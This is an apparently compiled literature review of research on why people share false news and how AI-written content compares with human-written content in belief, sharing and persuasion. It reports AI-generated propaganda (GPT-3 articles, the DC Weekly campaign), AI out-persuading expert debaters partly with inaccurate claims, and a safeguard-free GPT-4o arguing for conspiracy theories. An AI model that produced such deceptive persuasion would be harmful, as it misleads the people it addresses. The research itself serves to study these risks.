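Osmundsen and colleagues matched people's survey answers to their Twitter accounts, so they could see both what people believed and what they posted. They tied the sharing of fake news to hatred of the other party. Such sharing was rare, according to their article for Brookings. Of the 2.7 million tweets they collected, 85,344 linked to national news sites, and 3,269 of these went to sites with a history of publishing fake news.

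Calianos, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment*, tested whether hostility to the other party causes people to share false news or is only correlated with it. The 785 participants were Americans who shared political news on social media. They played a two-round game about money with someone they believed to be from the other party. The other player was actually a program that allocated each participant either $8 or nothing in both rounds. Those allocated the money then felt less hostile to the other party, relative to their own, than those allocated nothing, but they were no less willing to share false headlines. The estimated effect on sharing was an increase of 0.12 points on a six-point scale, which was indistinguishable from zero.

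This is weaker evidence against Osmundsen and colleagues than it looks, because the game changed people's feelings by only 0.15 standard deviations. If a whole standard deviation of extra hostility made people 0.2 points more willing to share, the game would reduce willingness by only 0.03 points, which a sample of this size could not detect. The experiment does suggest that a brief pleasant encounter with an opponent won't do much to reduce the sharing of false news.

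Hostility in the content itself also matters. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Users shared posts about the opposing side about twice as often as posts about the account's own side. Each additional word about the opposing side increased the odds of a share by 67%. Most people who follow a partisan outlet presumably agree with it, so both kinds of post would tend to confirm their beliefs. Some confirming posts are therefore shared much more than others. The cyclists would probably share a picture of a badly parked police car more than one of a well-designed bike rack, although both fit their beliefs.

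In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) found that misinformation sources on Facebook and Twitter provoked more outrage than trustworthy ones, and that outrage helped misinformation spread at least as much as it helped trustworthy news. In their experiments, people were also more willing to share misinformation without reading it first if it provoked outrage. But outrage doesn't necessarily mean agreement. An angry reaction to the police car picture could come from a cyclist angry at the police or from an officer's wife angry at the cyclists.

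Marie and Petersen came closest to measuring how a story's fit with a group's beliefs affects real sharing. They reanalysed 1,308 of the Twitter users in Osmundsen and colleagues' sample who had also said which way their followers leaned. Users with more like-minded followers shared more news from reputable outlets on their own side and less from those on the other side. The statistical model estimates that a user with the least like-minded followers shares about 8 stories from outlets on their own side and 11 from those on the other side, compared with about 48 and 1 for a user with the most like-minded followers.

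Those are the two extremes, and the lower one is far from the average user. An increase of one standard deviation in like-mindedness was associated with 44% more congenial shares and 25% fewer uncongenial ones. For sites known for false news, the results depended on the list of sites and the statistical model, perhaps because people shared so little from those sites.

Even these share counts do not show how strongly people prefer to share congenial news, because people in like-minded networks probably see more of it. If a user's feed contains 90 congenial stories and 10 uncongenial ones, and she shares 2% of each, she will on average share nine times as many congenial stories as uncongenial ones, even though she has no preference between them.

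### Experiments with headlines

An experimenter can avoid this problem by showing everyone the same number of congenial and uncongenial items. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) did this with true and false political headlines, which they showed to about 1,000 Americans. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and others said whether they would consider sharing it. Willingness to share depended more on politics than on truth. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

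| Difference between headlines | Effect on judging them accurate | Effect on willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| True instead of false | +55.9 | +5.9 |
| Suits the participant's politics instead of the other side's | +10.1 | +19.3 |

Truth had over five times as much influence as political fit on what people judged accurate, but political fit had over three times as much influence as truth on what they would share. Participants who rated accuracy judged only 18% of the false headlines that suited their politics to be accurate, while those asked about sharing would consider sharing 37% of them. Many people must therefore have been willing to share headlines they would have recognised as false if asked. In the experiment that PsyPost described, however, political fit mattered more than truth even for belief.

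The 19-point gap is probably the best single baseline for experiments on AI content, because most of those also measure intentions to share. Ceylan and colleagues found gaps of similar size, 18 and 29 points, but those figures are shaky. A 19-point gap can't carry over directly to a real platform if people there share only around one in every hundred posts they see. The ratio between the two share rates is more likely to carry over. The headlines were also about American politics and usually favoured one party. A picture of a blocked bike lane might produce a smaller effect, or a larger one among people who care more about cycling than about elections.

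In most like-minded groups, content that fits the sharer's beliefs also fits the audience's. Marie and Petersen separated these two factors in an experiment with 1,735 Democrats and Republicans. Participants imagined a Facebook group about a hobby, such as a game or a sport, where politics often came up and most members supported one party. They then rated how likely they would be to share 24 political stories there. On average, they were 0.32 standard deviations more willing to share stories that suited their own politics. They were also 0.29 standard deviations more willing to share these stories with a group on their own side than with one on the other side. The group's politics had no clear effect on their willingness to share stories that went against their own views.

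The description of the group probably exaggerated this audience effect. Describing members as sometimes "pretty mean" to people who disagreed with them and full of praise for those who agreed was a heavy hint about how to respond. Marie and Petersen also did not test a mixed audience, so it is unclear whether the allies encouraged sharing or the opponents discouraged it.

Other members' reactions may also affect belief. *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility* (Traberg, Harjani and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 20,477 people in total. The experiments measured how reliable people found misleading headlines, but not whether they would share them. Counts of likes, retweets and comments did not make the headlines more convincing. In the largest experiment, the average reliability rating was 2.68 with high counts, 2.76 with low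 counts and 3.07 with no counts.

Reliability ratings rose more when participants saw signs that other people believed a headline. Participants who saw that most earlier participants had judged a headline reliable gave an average rating of 2.83, compared with 2.34 for those who saw no such information. Comments that assumed the headline was true had a weaker effect, and that effect was clear only after the researchers excluded people who had failed an attention check. Participants also found headlines more reliable when they came from a news outlet on their own side, but only if the outlet was credible. Outlets on the other side did not affect the ratings.

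In the cycling group, forty likes under the police car picture might therefore add little to its credibility, while a comment like "that's the third time this week" could add more. Such comments would also be more common in a group that already agrees with the picture. So a like-minded group can make a claim more believable, largely regardless of any individual's bias.

### Homophily, exposure and ranking

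Suppose that 95% of the reposts of the police car picture come from inside the cycling group. Several explanations would fit that figure. The most obvious is that the picture confirmed what the cyclists believed. Cyclists may also know mostly other cyclists, so that almost nobody else saw it. Many may have found the picture separately, on a local news site for instance, and posted it without influencing each other. Or Facebook's ranking may have put the picture at the top of cyclists' feeds and left it out of everyone else's.

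Researchers can separate the effect of seeing a post from the effect of having similar tastes by randomly deciding who sees it. Bakshy, Rosenn and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion*, did this with 253 million Facebook users by hiding some of the links their friends had shared. People who could see a friend's link were about seven times as likely to share it as people from whom it was hidden, and they shared it sooner. Friends therefore pass things on to each other, but those who shared a hidden link must have found it elsewhere, so some apparent copying is just similar people finding the same things. The experiment did not vary whether the links suited people's beliefs, so it cannot show how much of the sevenfold difference depends on agreement.

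The relative importance of influence and homophily may also change as a post spreads. Liang (2021), in *Decreasing social contagion effects in diffusion cascades*, separated one user's influence on another from homophily by matching users on followers. Influence became weaker with each step away from the original post, while homophily became more important. A long chain of like-minded sharers is therefore not good evidence that each one persuaded the next to share, because later sharers might have posted something similar anyway.

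The structure of a group can also help a post spread. *Echo chambers and viral misinformation* describes a simulation of "complex contagion", where people share something only after several of their contacts have done so. Overlapping contacts slow the spread if one exposure is enough, but help it if people share a post only after seeing it from two or three friends. In the simulation, grouping people with an unusual view together was enough to make a story that fitted their view more viral, because the group could give it enough initial support to reach the wider network. The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how often people on real platforms wait for a second or third exposure.

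Ranking is hard for outsiders to study because they rarely know what a feed left out. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) partly solved this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* by comparing the tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected for users with those they would have seen in chronological order. The ranking showed them more emotional tweets and more hostility towards the other side. This complicates the finding that users share posts about opponents twice as often. People may be keener to share such posts, but platforms may also have shown them to more people, and share counts don't separate the two effects.

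## Experiments on believing and sharing AI-made and human-made news

If AI-made posts appeal to people more than human-made ones do, the difference should appear even when readers don't know who made them. Several teams have tested this by showing people both kinds without naming the author, then asking how believable each is and, in some cases, whether they would share it. Because the researchers decide who sees what, a platform's ranking and the tastes of people's friends can't distort the comparison.

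### A test in 27 countries

Stefkovics and Gere ran the largest of these experiments in May and June 2025, in an online survey of about 1,000 people in each of 27 European countries. Every item was about the war in Ukraine. The human-made items were real stories from news outlets and false ones based on known misinformation. To make the AI items, they gave the headlines to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked for a short news item with a similar title, more detail and a picture. (The paper counts 24 items in total, although it also describes eight real and eight false originals, which would make 32 items if each had an AI version.)

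Each respondent read eight items, two for each combination of author and truth, and never saw both versions of the same story. After each item, respondents rated from 1 to 4 how real it seemed and how likely they would be to share it on social media.

| Items | How real they seemed | Likelihood of sharing | Willing to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | 2.40 | 1.86 | 31% |
| Human-made | 2.34 | 1.84 | 29% |
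| Real | 2.60 | 1.93 | 34% |
| False | 2.15 | 1.76 | 26% |

In a statistical model that adjusted for respondents' characteristics, AI authorship raised perceived accuracy by 0.08 standard deviations and sharing intention by 0.02. Falsity had much larger effects, with false human-made items scoring 0.50 standard deviations lower than real human-made items on perceived accuracy and 0.20 lower on sharing intention. False AI-made items scored 0.43 and 0.18 lower than real human-made items, so AI authorship raised scores by about the same small amount for false items as for real ones.

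The two-percentage-point gap in willingness to share is also small compared with the effect of political fit. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues found that Americans were 19 points more willing to share headlines that suited their politics than headlines that suited the other side. The two experiments differ in topic, country and scale, but political fit would have to matter far less in Europe for AI authorship to have a similar effect.

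The standard errors of these estimates are only about 0.01, because the experiment produced more than 200,000 ratings. But respondents rated a small set of items, and the statistical model allows for differences between respondents and between countries, not between items. If quirks of wording and pictures made items' average ratings vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between 12 AI items and 12 human-made ones would have a standard error of about 0.08, as large as the effect on perceived accuracy. The estimates are therefore much less precise for AI-made news in general than for these particular items. Stefkovics and Gere warn that the lack of a difference may reflect the particular headlines or model outputs.

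An AI item also differed from its human-made counterpart in title, text and picture, so a convincing picture could have made up for dull text, or the other way round. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, found that people believed false headlines more when the AI-made image was realistic and seemed to provide strong evidence for the claim. Separating the effects would require combining each text with each picture. Translation may also have blurred the comparison, because local experts translated the items from English and most respondents read a human translation of what GPT-4o had written.

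The gap between AI-made and human-made items was minimal among both liberals and conservatives. This does not answer question (c), whether confirming beliefs gives AI content a larger advantage than it gives human-made content, because a scale from "strongly liberal" to "strongly conservative" does not measure whether a particular story confirms a reader's beliefs. For example, a conservative who wants to send more weapons to Ukraine and one who wants to lift sanctions on Russia could give the same answer on that scale, but a story that pleased one would annoy the other.

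The effects of a story's fit with readers' beliefs can also cancel out. For example, AI authorship might add 0.2 points to the sharing score of a story that confirms the reader's view of the war and subtract 0.2 from one that conflicts with it. If every respondent saw as many confirming stories as conflicting ones, the average effect of AI authorship would be zero, whatever the respondents' ideology. The answer to (c) would still be a clear yes. To detect this effect, researchers would have to ask respondents for their views on the war and determine which side each story favours.

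### Why earlier experiments disagreed

The earliest of these experiments, reported in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), used OpenAI's GPT-2, a 2019 model much weaker than those in later experiments. In one experiment, people read either a *New York Times* story about North Korea's protest over a seized cargo ship or a text that GPT-2 had continued from the story's opening, then rated its credibility. The researchers had discarded outputs with obvious errors, but one text they kept has an ambassador talking about "legitimate game-show celebrations" (*Appendix*, 2020). They nevertheless concluded that people largely could not tell AI text from human text. Many participants were probably not reading very closely, which may also be true of people scrolling through a feed.

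In another of their experiments, 609 people rated stories that GPT-2 had written and a simple program had cleaned up, without anyone selecting the best ones. No two people read the same story, so the results didn't depend on the quirks of a few stories. Later researchers could easily have done the same.

GPT-3 did slightly better than human authors at making false claims believable. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, summarise the experiment, which Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani published in 2023. The 697 participants, from five English-speaking countries, judged whether tweets on topics such as climate change and vaccine safety were true. They scored an average of 0.92 at recognising false tweets written by Twitter users and 0.89 at recognising those written by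 GPT-3. If the scores are proportions, participants believed 8% of the false human tweets and 11% of the false AI ones. The experiment did not measure willingness to share.

*Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news* (Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2024) measured both belief and sharing, and found the opposite result for belief. In the experiment, 988 Americans saw 20 false claims about COVID-19, ten from people and ten from GPT-4. Participants judged about 50% of the human-made claims to be accurate but only 36% of GPT-4's. They were almost equally willing to share both kinds (11.6% for human-made claims and 11.9% for GPT-4's). With nearly 18,000 answers, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of 1.5 percentage points.

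People believed GPT-4's claims less, by 13 points, but there was no visible difference in whether they would share them. Across all the claims, the correlation between how accurate people found a claim and whether they would share it was only 0.16. Someone who measured only belief would have concluded that GPT-4's claims were less likely to spread.

The comparison put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. The ten human-made claims came from fact-checking sites and an earlier study of misinformation. Fact-checkers tend to look at claims that have already attracted attention, so these ten had probably drawn more of it than most false claims people made up during the pandemic. GPT-4 was asked only for "an incorrect statement about COVID-19", not for a convincing one or one that would suit a particular audience. One of its claims was that the virus spreads only in cold weather or dry places. Participants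 may also have seen some of the human-made claims before, and repetition makes claims seem truer.

| Experiment | Model | What the model wrote | Belief | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreps and colleagues | GPT-2 | continuations of real news stories | people mostly couldn't tell AI text from human text | asked, but not a main finding |
| Spitale and colleagues | GPT-3 | tweets on set topics | false AI tweets slightly more believable | not measured |
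| Bashardoust and colleagues | GPT-4 | new false claims | AI claims less believable | no clear difference |
| Stefkovics and Gere | GPT-4o | new versions of existing stories | AI items slightly more believable | almost no difference |

GPT-4 was more capable than GPT-3 but did worse against its human competition, so model quality can't explain this pattern. Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that human tweets contain grammatical mistakes that help readers spot false ones, while news is usually free of mistakes whoever writes it. That could explain GPT-3's advantage with tweets but not GPT-4's disadvantage with news, since equally polished claims should have done equally well.

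The choice of human-written material for comparison probably matters more. GPT-3's output was compared with that of Twitter users, and GPT-4's with claims that had already been successful. GPT-4o was given the headline of an existing story, so it did not have to invent a claim. The measures also differed, from a true-or-false judgement to a four- or five-point rating. This makes the sizes of the effects hard to compare, but is unlikely to have reversed their direction.

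In the two experiments with a clear comparison, AI authorship made almost no difference to sharing. The experiments involved different topics, countries and prompts, which makes their similar results more convincing. However, all four models are now old, and a newer one might write more appealing items, especially if prompted to.

Williams and colleagues found that people were more likely to mistake AI writing for human writing when it came from newer models. Their 2,340 British participants read false or misleading election material, including news articles, tweets and replies, and guessed whether a person or an AI had written each item. The AI material came from 13 models released between 2019 and 2024. For nine of the models, participants judged the items to be human-written more than half the time. The rates were highest for Meta's Llama 3 (62%) and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro (59%), above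 the rates for the human-written items shown with them.

People may not believe or share material just because it passes for human-written. Participants also knew that the material was fictional and that their task was to spot AI, so the experiment was not a blind test of appeal. Its clearest practical result is the estimate by Williams and colleagues that ten articles a day for a month would cost about $4,500 from a commercial content service and $0.30 from Gemini. In the branching model, the lower cost is a reason to expect more items, but not a higher chance that each viewer shares one.

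### Experiments that include readers' beliefs

Kreps and colleagues also ran an experiment with everything needed to answer (c). They took three stories about migrants heading for the US border, one each from HuffPost (left), the Associated Press (centre) and Fox News (right). GPT-2 wrote a new version of each story from its first sentence. Each of the 1,506 participants read one story, either an original, a GPT-2 version or a GPT-2 version with a warning. They named their party beforehand, and afterwards they rated the story's credibility and said whether they would share it.

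Kreps and colleagues concluded that partisanship affected how credible people found the stories, some of which were AI-written. Answering (c) requires comparing the size of that effect between AI-written and human-written stories, and the experiment was too small to do that well. Each version had about 167 readers. If Democrats with the HuffPost story and Republicans with the Fox story count as matches, and the reverse as mismatches, about 125 people saw each combination of author and fit. If around half of people call a story credible, groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two effects only if it is at least about 25 percentage points. In Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues' experiment, political fit itself raised belief by only 10 points and sharing by 19.

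Each combination of slant and author also had only one text, and some of the AI texts were strange. The *Appendix* shows that GPT-2's version of the Associated Press story brings the president of Ukraine into a report on the Mexican border, while its version of the Fox story mentions law enforcement inside NASA. A difference between the left-wing and right-wing AI stories could easily come from one being more nonsensical than the other.

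Manghi, in *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, measured fit more carefully. In a laboratory in Rome, 76 participants gave their positions on foreign policy, immigration, the economy and LGBT rights on scales from 0 to 10, where higher numbers were more conservative. They then judged whether 30 short news items were true. Manghi calculated how well each item fitted each participant's position on the same issue:

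$$\text{congruence} = \frac{R-5}{5} \times L$$

*R* is the participant's answer. *L* is +1 if the item, if true, would support the conservative side, and −1 if it would support the progressive side. Someone who answers 8 on immigration has a congruence of 0.6 with a story about excessive numbers of migrants and −0.6 with a story about the benefits they bring. Someone who answers 5 has a congruence of 0 with both. Unlike a general ideology score, this measure can represent a participant who is conservative about the economy and progressive about LGBT rights.

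The experiment had three phases, each with seven true and three false items. In the first phase, the false items were human-made claims that had really circulated. In the second, a model from the GPT-4 family wrote the false items to support one side or the other, and nobody told the participants. In the third, an AI again wrote the false items, and participants also saw another AI's estimate of how likely each item was to be true.

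Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the phases. Participants tended to accept false items that suited their political views and reject true ones that didn't. Manghi reports that this tendency became stronger in the third phase, when AI became an explicit part of the task. The increase may therefore depend more on what participants knew about AI than on who wrote the items.

Comparing the first two phases addresses undisclosed authorship. Each phase had only about 228 judgements of false items, so this comparison too could detect only very large differences in the effect of fit with participants' beliefs. Everyone completed the phases in the same order and saw different items in each, so practice, tiredness or the choice of items could have strengthened or hidden an effect. Manghi therefore doesn't treat the differences between phases as pure effects of AI.

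Participants also earned €5 for a correct answer on one randomly chosen item from each phase. Since such payments reduce partisan bias, fit may have more influence without them. The task did not include sharing.

*Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (Song, Suau and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,601 participants in Spain and Britain. Each participant read three news items based on false stories, about harmful radiation from electric cars, a new official definition of "woman" and a COVID-19 vaccine that created a new blood type. People wrote half the items and ChatGPT wrote the other half, and each item supported the false story, opposed it or was neutral. Whether a person or ChatGPT wrote an item made no significant difference to trust overall, but the topic, the slant and the reader's politics did.

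However, the gap between ChatGPT and the human writers varied with the combination of topic and slant. This is a hint that averages can hide real effects of authorship, but it is not yet evidence for (c), because the same slanted article about vaccines can fit one reader's beliefs and not another's. Each combination of topic, slant and author also had only two or three texts per country, so one unusually good or bad article could have produced much of the variation.

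Williams and colleagues' results on political leaning bear indirectly on (c). Participants further to the right were slightly more likely to mistake right-wing AI-written posts for human-written ones. For participants one standard deviation further right, the odds were 8% higher for posts about a politician and 12% higher for posts giving a false voting date, which would turn a 50% chance into about 52% or 53%. Left-leaning participants showed no such tendency with left-wing posts. The analysis covered only AI-written posts, so it can't show whether right-leaning participants were just as ready to attribute human-written right-wing posts to people.

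AI can also make it easier for people to accept news that challenges their beliefs. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), conservatives rated opinion headlines from the liberal broadcaster MSNBC, either as published or after a language model had replaced the emotive and moralised words. The study concludes that this rewriting makes people more receptive to news from the other side, though less so than language models predict. If it also made people more willing to share news that challenges their beliefs, without doing the same for news that confirms them, it would reduce the advantage of confirming news. The answer to (c) may therefore depend on what someone asks the AI to do, since asking it to calm a headline down would probably have the opposite effect to asking it to make the cyclists angry.

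### What stated intentions miss

In the experiments in *Moralization and extremism robustly amplify myside sharing*, people said they would rather share news that supported their own side, whether it was true or false. In two of the experiments, this preference was stronger among Democrats than Republicans, although neither was designed to compare the parties. Stated intentions can therefore detect the effect of fit with people's beliefs, so the near-zero effect of AI authorship is unlikely to mean simply that people answer questions about sharing at random.

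A bigger problem is that sharing scores were already low in Stefkovics and Gere's experiment, averaging about 1.85 on a scale that starts at 1, with around 70% of answers on the unwilling side. Someone who would definitely not share a human-made story that conflicts with their views can't give a lower answer for an AI-made one. If synthetic-looking content puts people off mainly when they disagree with it, the scale will understate that effect. That effect is one of the more plausible reasons the answer to (c) could be yes.

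Even a precise estimate of a small difference in sharing intentions would leave its effect on actual spread uncertain. An increase in intentions from 29% to 31% is a relative increase of 7%. If real sharing also rose by 7%, the average cascade in the branching model would grow from 1.30 to 1.33 posts at an *R* of 0.23. But among the American headlines that Mosleh and colleagues studied, an extra 20 points of willingness to share corresponded to ten times as many shares on Twitter. At that rate, two extra points would mean about 26% more shares. Neither conversion is reliable for such a small difference.

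Stefkovics and Gere, like Bashardoust and colleagues, asked participants how accurate each item was before asking whether they would share it. According to the inattention account, that question should make people less willing to share what they don't believe. This makes it more surprising that Bashardoust and colleagues found that GPT-4's claims were less believable but no less likely to be shared. Their participants were also unusually attentive. Of the 3,610 people who started, only 1,185 passed the attention tests and finished, and the researchers then removed the 193 who admitted to answering at random or looking things up.

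Asking people what they have already shared has different problems. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of research on synthetic media, criticises several studies that asked participants whether they had recently shared a deepfake and later discovered that it was a hoax. That question misses every deepfake that people never recognised. In the cycling group, most people who shared the picture of the police car might honestly answer no, because nobody there has much reason to check it.

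None of the sharing questions specified an audience. "Social media" could mean a cycling group to one person and relatives to another. In Marie and Petersen's experiment, people were 0.29 standard deviations more willing to share congenial stories with a group of allies than with a group of opponents. That is more than ten times the effect of AI authorship on sharing in the European experiment. In a group where approval is likely, AI authorship might matter more, or it might matter less because members will share almost anything that supports their side. We can't tell which from these questions because they didn't specify the group.

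The experiments also had no feed. In a feed, ranking by engagement can magnify small differences in appeal, and competition from better posts can erase them. An experiment that shows everyone eight items includes neither process and can't measure how quickly people would have shared the items.

Random assignment also rules out tailoring items to audiences, which may be AI's main advantage. The European experiment instructed GPT-4o to elaborate on a headline, not to please a particular reader, and randomly assigned who saw the result. On a real platform, someone might generate ten pictures of Station Road and post only the one most likely to annoy cyclists. That picture could spread widely even if cyclists would have shared an equally annoying photograph just as often.

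## Experiments on persuasion by AI-written text

Most experiments on AI and opinion measure whether a text changes people's minds, not whether they pass it on. Researchers either compare people who read a message with a control group who didn't, or ask the same people for their opinion before and after reading.

Suppose that *C* is the percentage who agree with a claim without reading anything and *T* is the percentage who agree after reading an article in favour of it. If the article puts nobody off, the fraction of the remaining people whom it wins over is:

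$$f = \frac{T - C}{100 - C}$$

If 90% of a cycling group's members already think that the police ignore blocked bike lanes, an article saying so can raise agreement by at most ten percentage points. But the members who already agree are probably the most likely to share it.

### Articles and short messages

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) ran an early benchmark study, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* They took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert Iranian or Russian campaigns, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each of the same topics. Each prompt contained a sentence or two from the original article and, as examples of style, three unrelated propaganda articles. In December 2021, 8,221 Americans each read articles on two of the topics and said whether they agreed with the main claims, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay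 for the US-Mexico border wall. Their opinions on the four topics they hadn't read about served as the control.

| What people had read on the topic | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without the articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with better-written prompts | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, with better-written prompts and only the best article on each topic | 52.7% |

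With very little human effort, GPT-3 produced articles that came within four percentage points of real propaganda in persuading readers. Most of the gap came from two of its 18 articles, which never made the intended claim. Without those two, the difference was not statistically significant.

The 52.7% figure is slightly too high because Goldstein and colleagues chose the best articles by how many readers agreed afterwards, which partly selects for luck. If about 400 people read each article, choosing the best of three equally good ones would add about two percentage points by chance. But a propagandist could do something similar by posting several versions and reusing whichever got the most reactions.

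By the formula above, the original propaganda persuaded 30% of the people who would not otherwise have agreed, and GPT-3's text persuaded 25%. In a group where 90% already agree, the same rates would raise agreement by 3.0 and 2.5 points. The gap between human and AI authors would shrink from 3.9 points to 0.5, which very few experiments could detect. The rates might also be lower in such a group. Few Americans probably had firm views on Saudi funding for the border wall, whereas a cyclist who still defends the police after years in the group has presumably heard the arguments.

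Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a propaganda site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet, in *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (unrelated to the similarly titled study of creators in India). The site copied stories almost word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit and RT, until 20 September 2023, when it began publishing AI rewrites of stories mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. Its operators carelessly left parts of the model's output in the published articles, including a note that one article "favors Republicans and Trump". They also used AI to score stories for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to rewrite.

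After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. The researchers can't rule out other causes, such as extra staff. The site also drew on a wider range of sources and published more about guns and crime, even after the researchers adjusted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

Their main measure of topic diversity is less convincing. It is the entropy of each article, averaged over all the articles in a period:

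$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here *p* is the share of an article that belongs to topic *i*. Entropy is zero for an article on a single topic and higher for one that mixes several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which means that individual articles became more mixed, not that the site covered more subjects. A site with 28 articles on 28 different subjects would score zero if each article kept to its subject.

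Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the site switched to AI writing. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement with their main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The site also changed its sources when it made the switch, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI writing.

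In the branching model, DC Weekly increased *N*, the number of items, without an obvious loss of quality. This would raise total views by a factor of at most 2.4, and by less if the articles competed for the same readers. However, the rewritten news may not have been what spread. The site's successes were invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, including one about President Zelenskyy's yachts that tens of thousands of people repeated on social media. Wack and colleagues think the other articles served mainly to make the site look genuine. If so, AI helped the invented stories spread without making any AI-written article popular.

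Other experiments with one-off messages also found AI roughly as persuasive as human writers. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people. Messages from early OpenAI models changed attitudes even on polarised policies such as a ban on assault weapons. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Seven of the 12 comparisons used one-off messages, and none of those messages came from a model newer than GPT-4.

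An earlier and much broader meta-analysis by Huang and Wang covered 121 experiments with 53,977 people. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, it found that AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing people's intentions. Willingness to share is an intention, so results on attitudes may not apply to it.

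### Conversations

Experiments on conversations with a model are larger and use newer models than experiments on articles, but they are weaker evidence about spread. People are unlikely to repost a ten-minute chat to an online community, except perhaps as a screenshot. A model in conversation can also answer each objection as it comes up, which a post can't do.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about political issues or, in some cases, read a 200-word message instead. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than its messages, a difference of 2.9 points on a 100-point scale, so the messages alone must have moved opinion by about 7 points. Conversations with GPT-4.5 were 52% more persuasive than its messages. A message roughly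 the length of a long post therefore had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

Newer models have become more persuasive than skilled humans in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI systems moved opinion by about 14 points on average, compared with 8.3 points for the debaters, or 9.7 after they had practised against the AI that outperformed them. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a chat about something non-political, while a conversation with a canvasser from a fundraising firm increased it by about 7 pence.

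The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it provided. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The same advantage may not exist for posts, because a picture caption might have only 15 words whether a person or an AI writes it.

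In the same experiment, AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started out relatively opposed to the AI's position (at the 25th percentile of agreement) and 3.7 points among those who started out relatively favourable (at the 75th percentile). Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that the more favourable group may have had less room to change.

Other researchers made sure that participants had room to change their views. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) first compared chatbots with a campaign video in favour of lower college fees for illegal immigrants. The chatbots increased support by 20 percentage points and the video by 13.5, but the conversations also took longer than the video, which lasted a minute or less. In their second experiment, the chatbot always argued against what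 the participant believed. This is a sensible way to study persuasion, but it excludes messages that confirm beliefs.

When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after their conversations with AI, its effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), a model became less persuasive as people dealt with it repeatedly, while human persuaders did not. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that AI will probably reinforce people's existing habits and exposure more than it changes public opinion. Persuasion experiments measure such reinforcement poorly, because people whose beliefs stay the same count as unpersuaded.

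### Conversations about conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against the theory. In the first of four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version of GPT-4o had similar effects.

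When the model argued against the theory, 16% of participants changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the average increase in belief to 4.6 points but left the average decrease at 11.0. Participants who had heard arguments in favour believed the theory less than they had at the start after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

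In the first two experiments, participants found the model more collaborative when it argued for the theory. The researchers suggest this was because the model affirmed something participants already found partly credible, which would fit the idea that people enjoy content that agrees with them. But across all four experiments, participants who heard arguments against the theory gave the model slightly better overall ratings, so the preference isn't well established.

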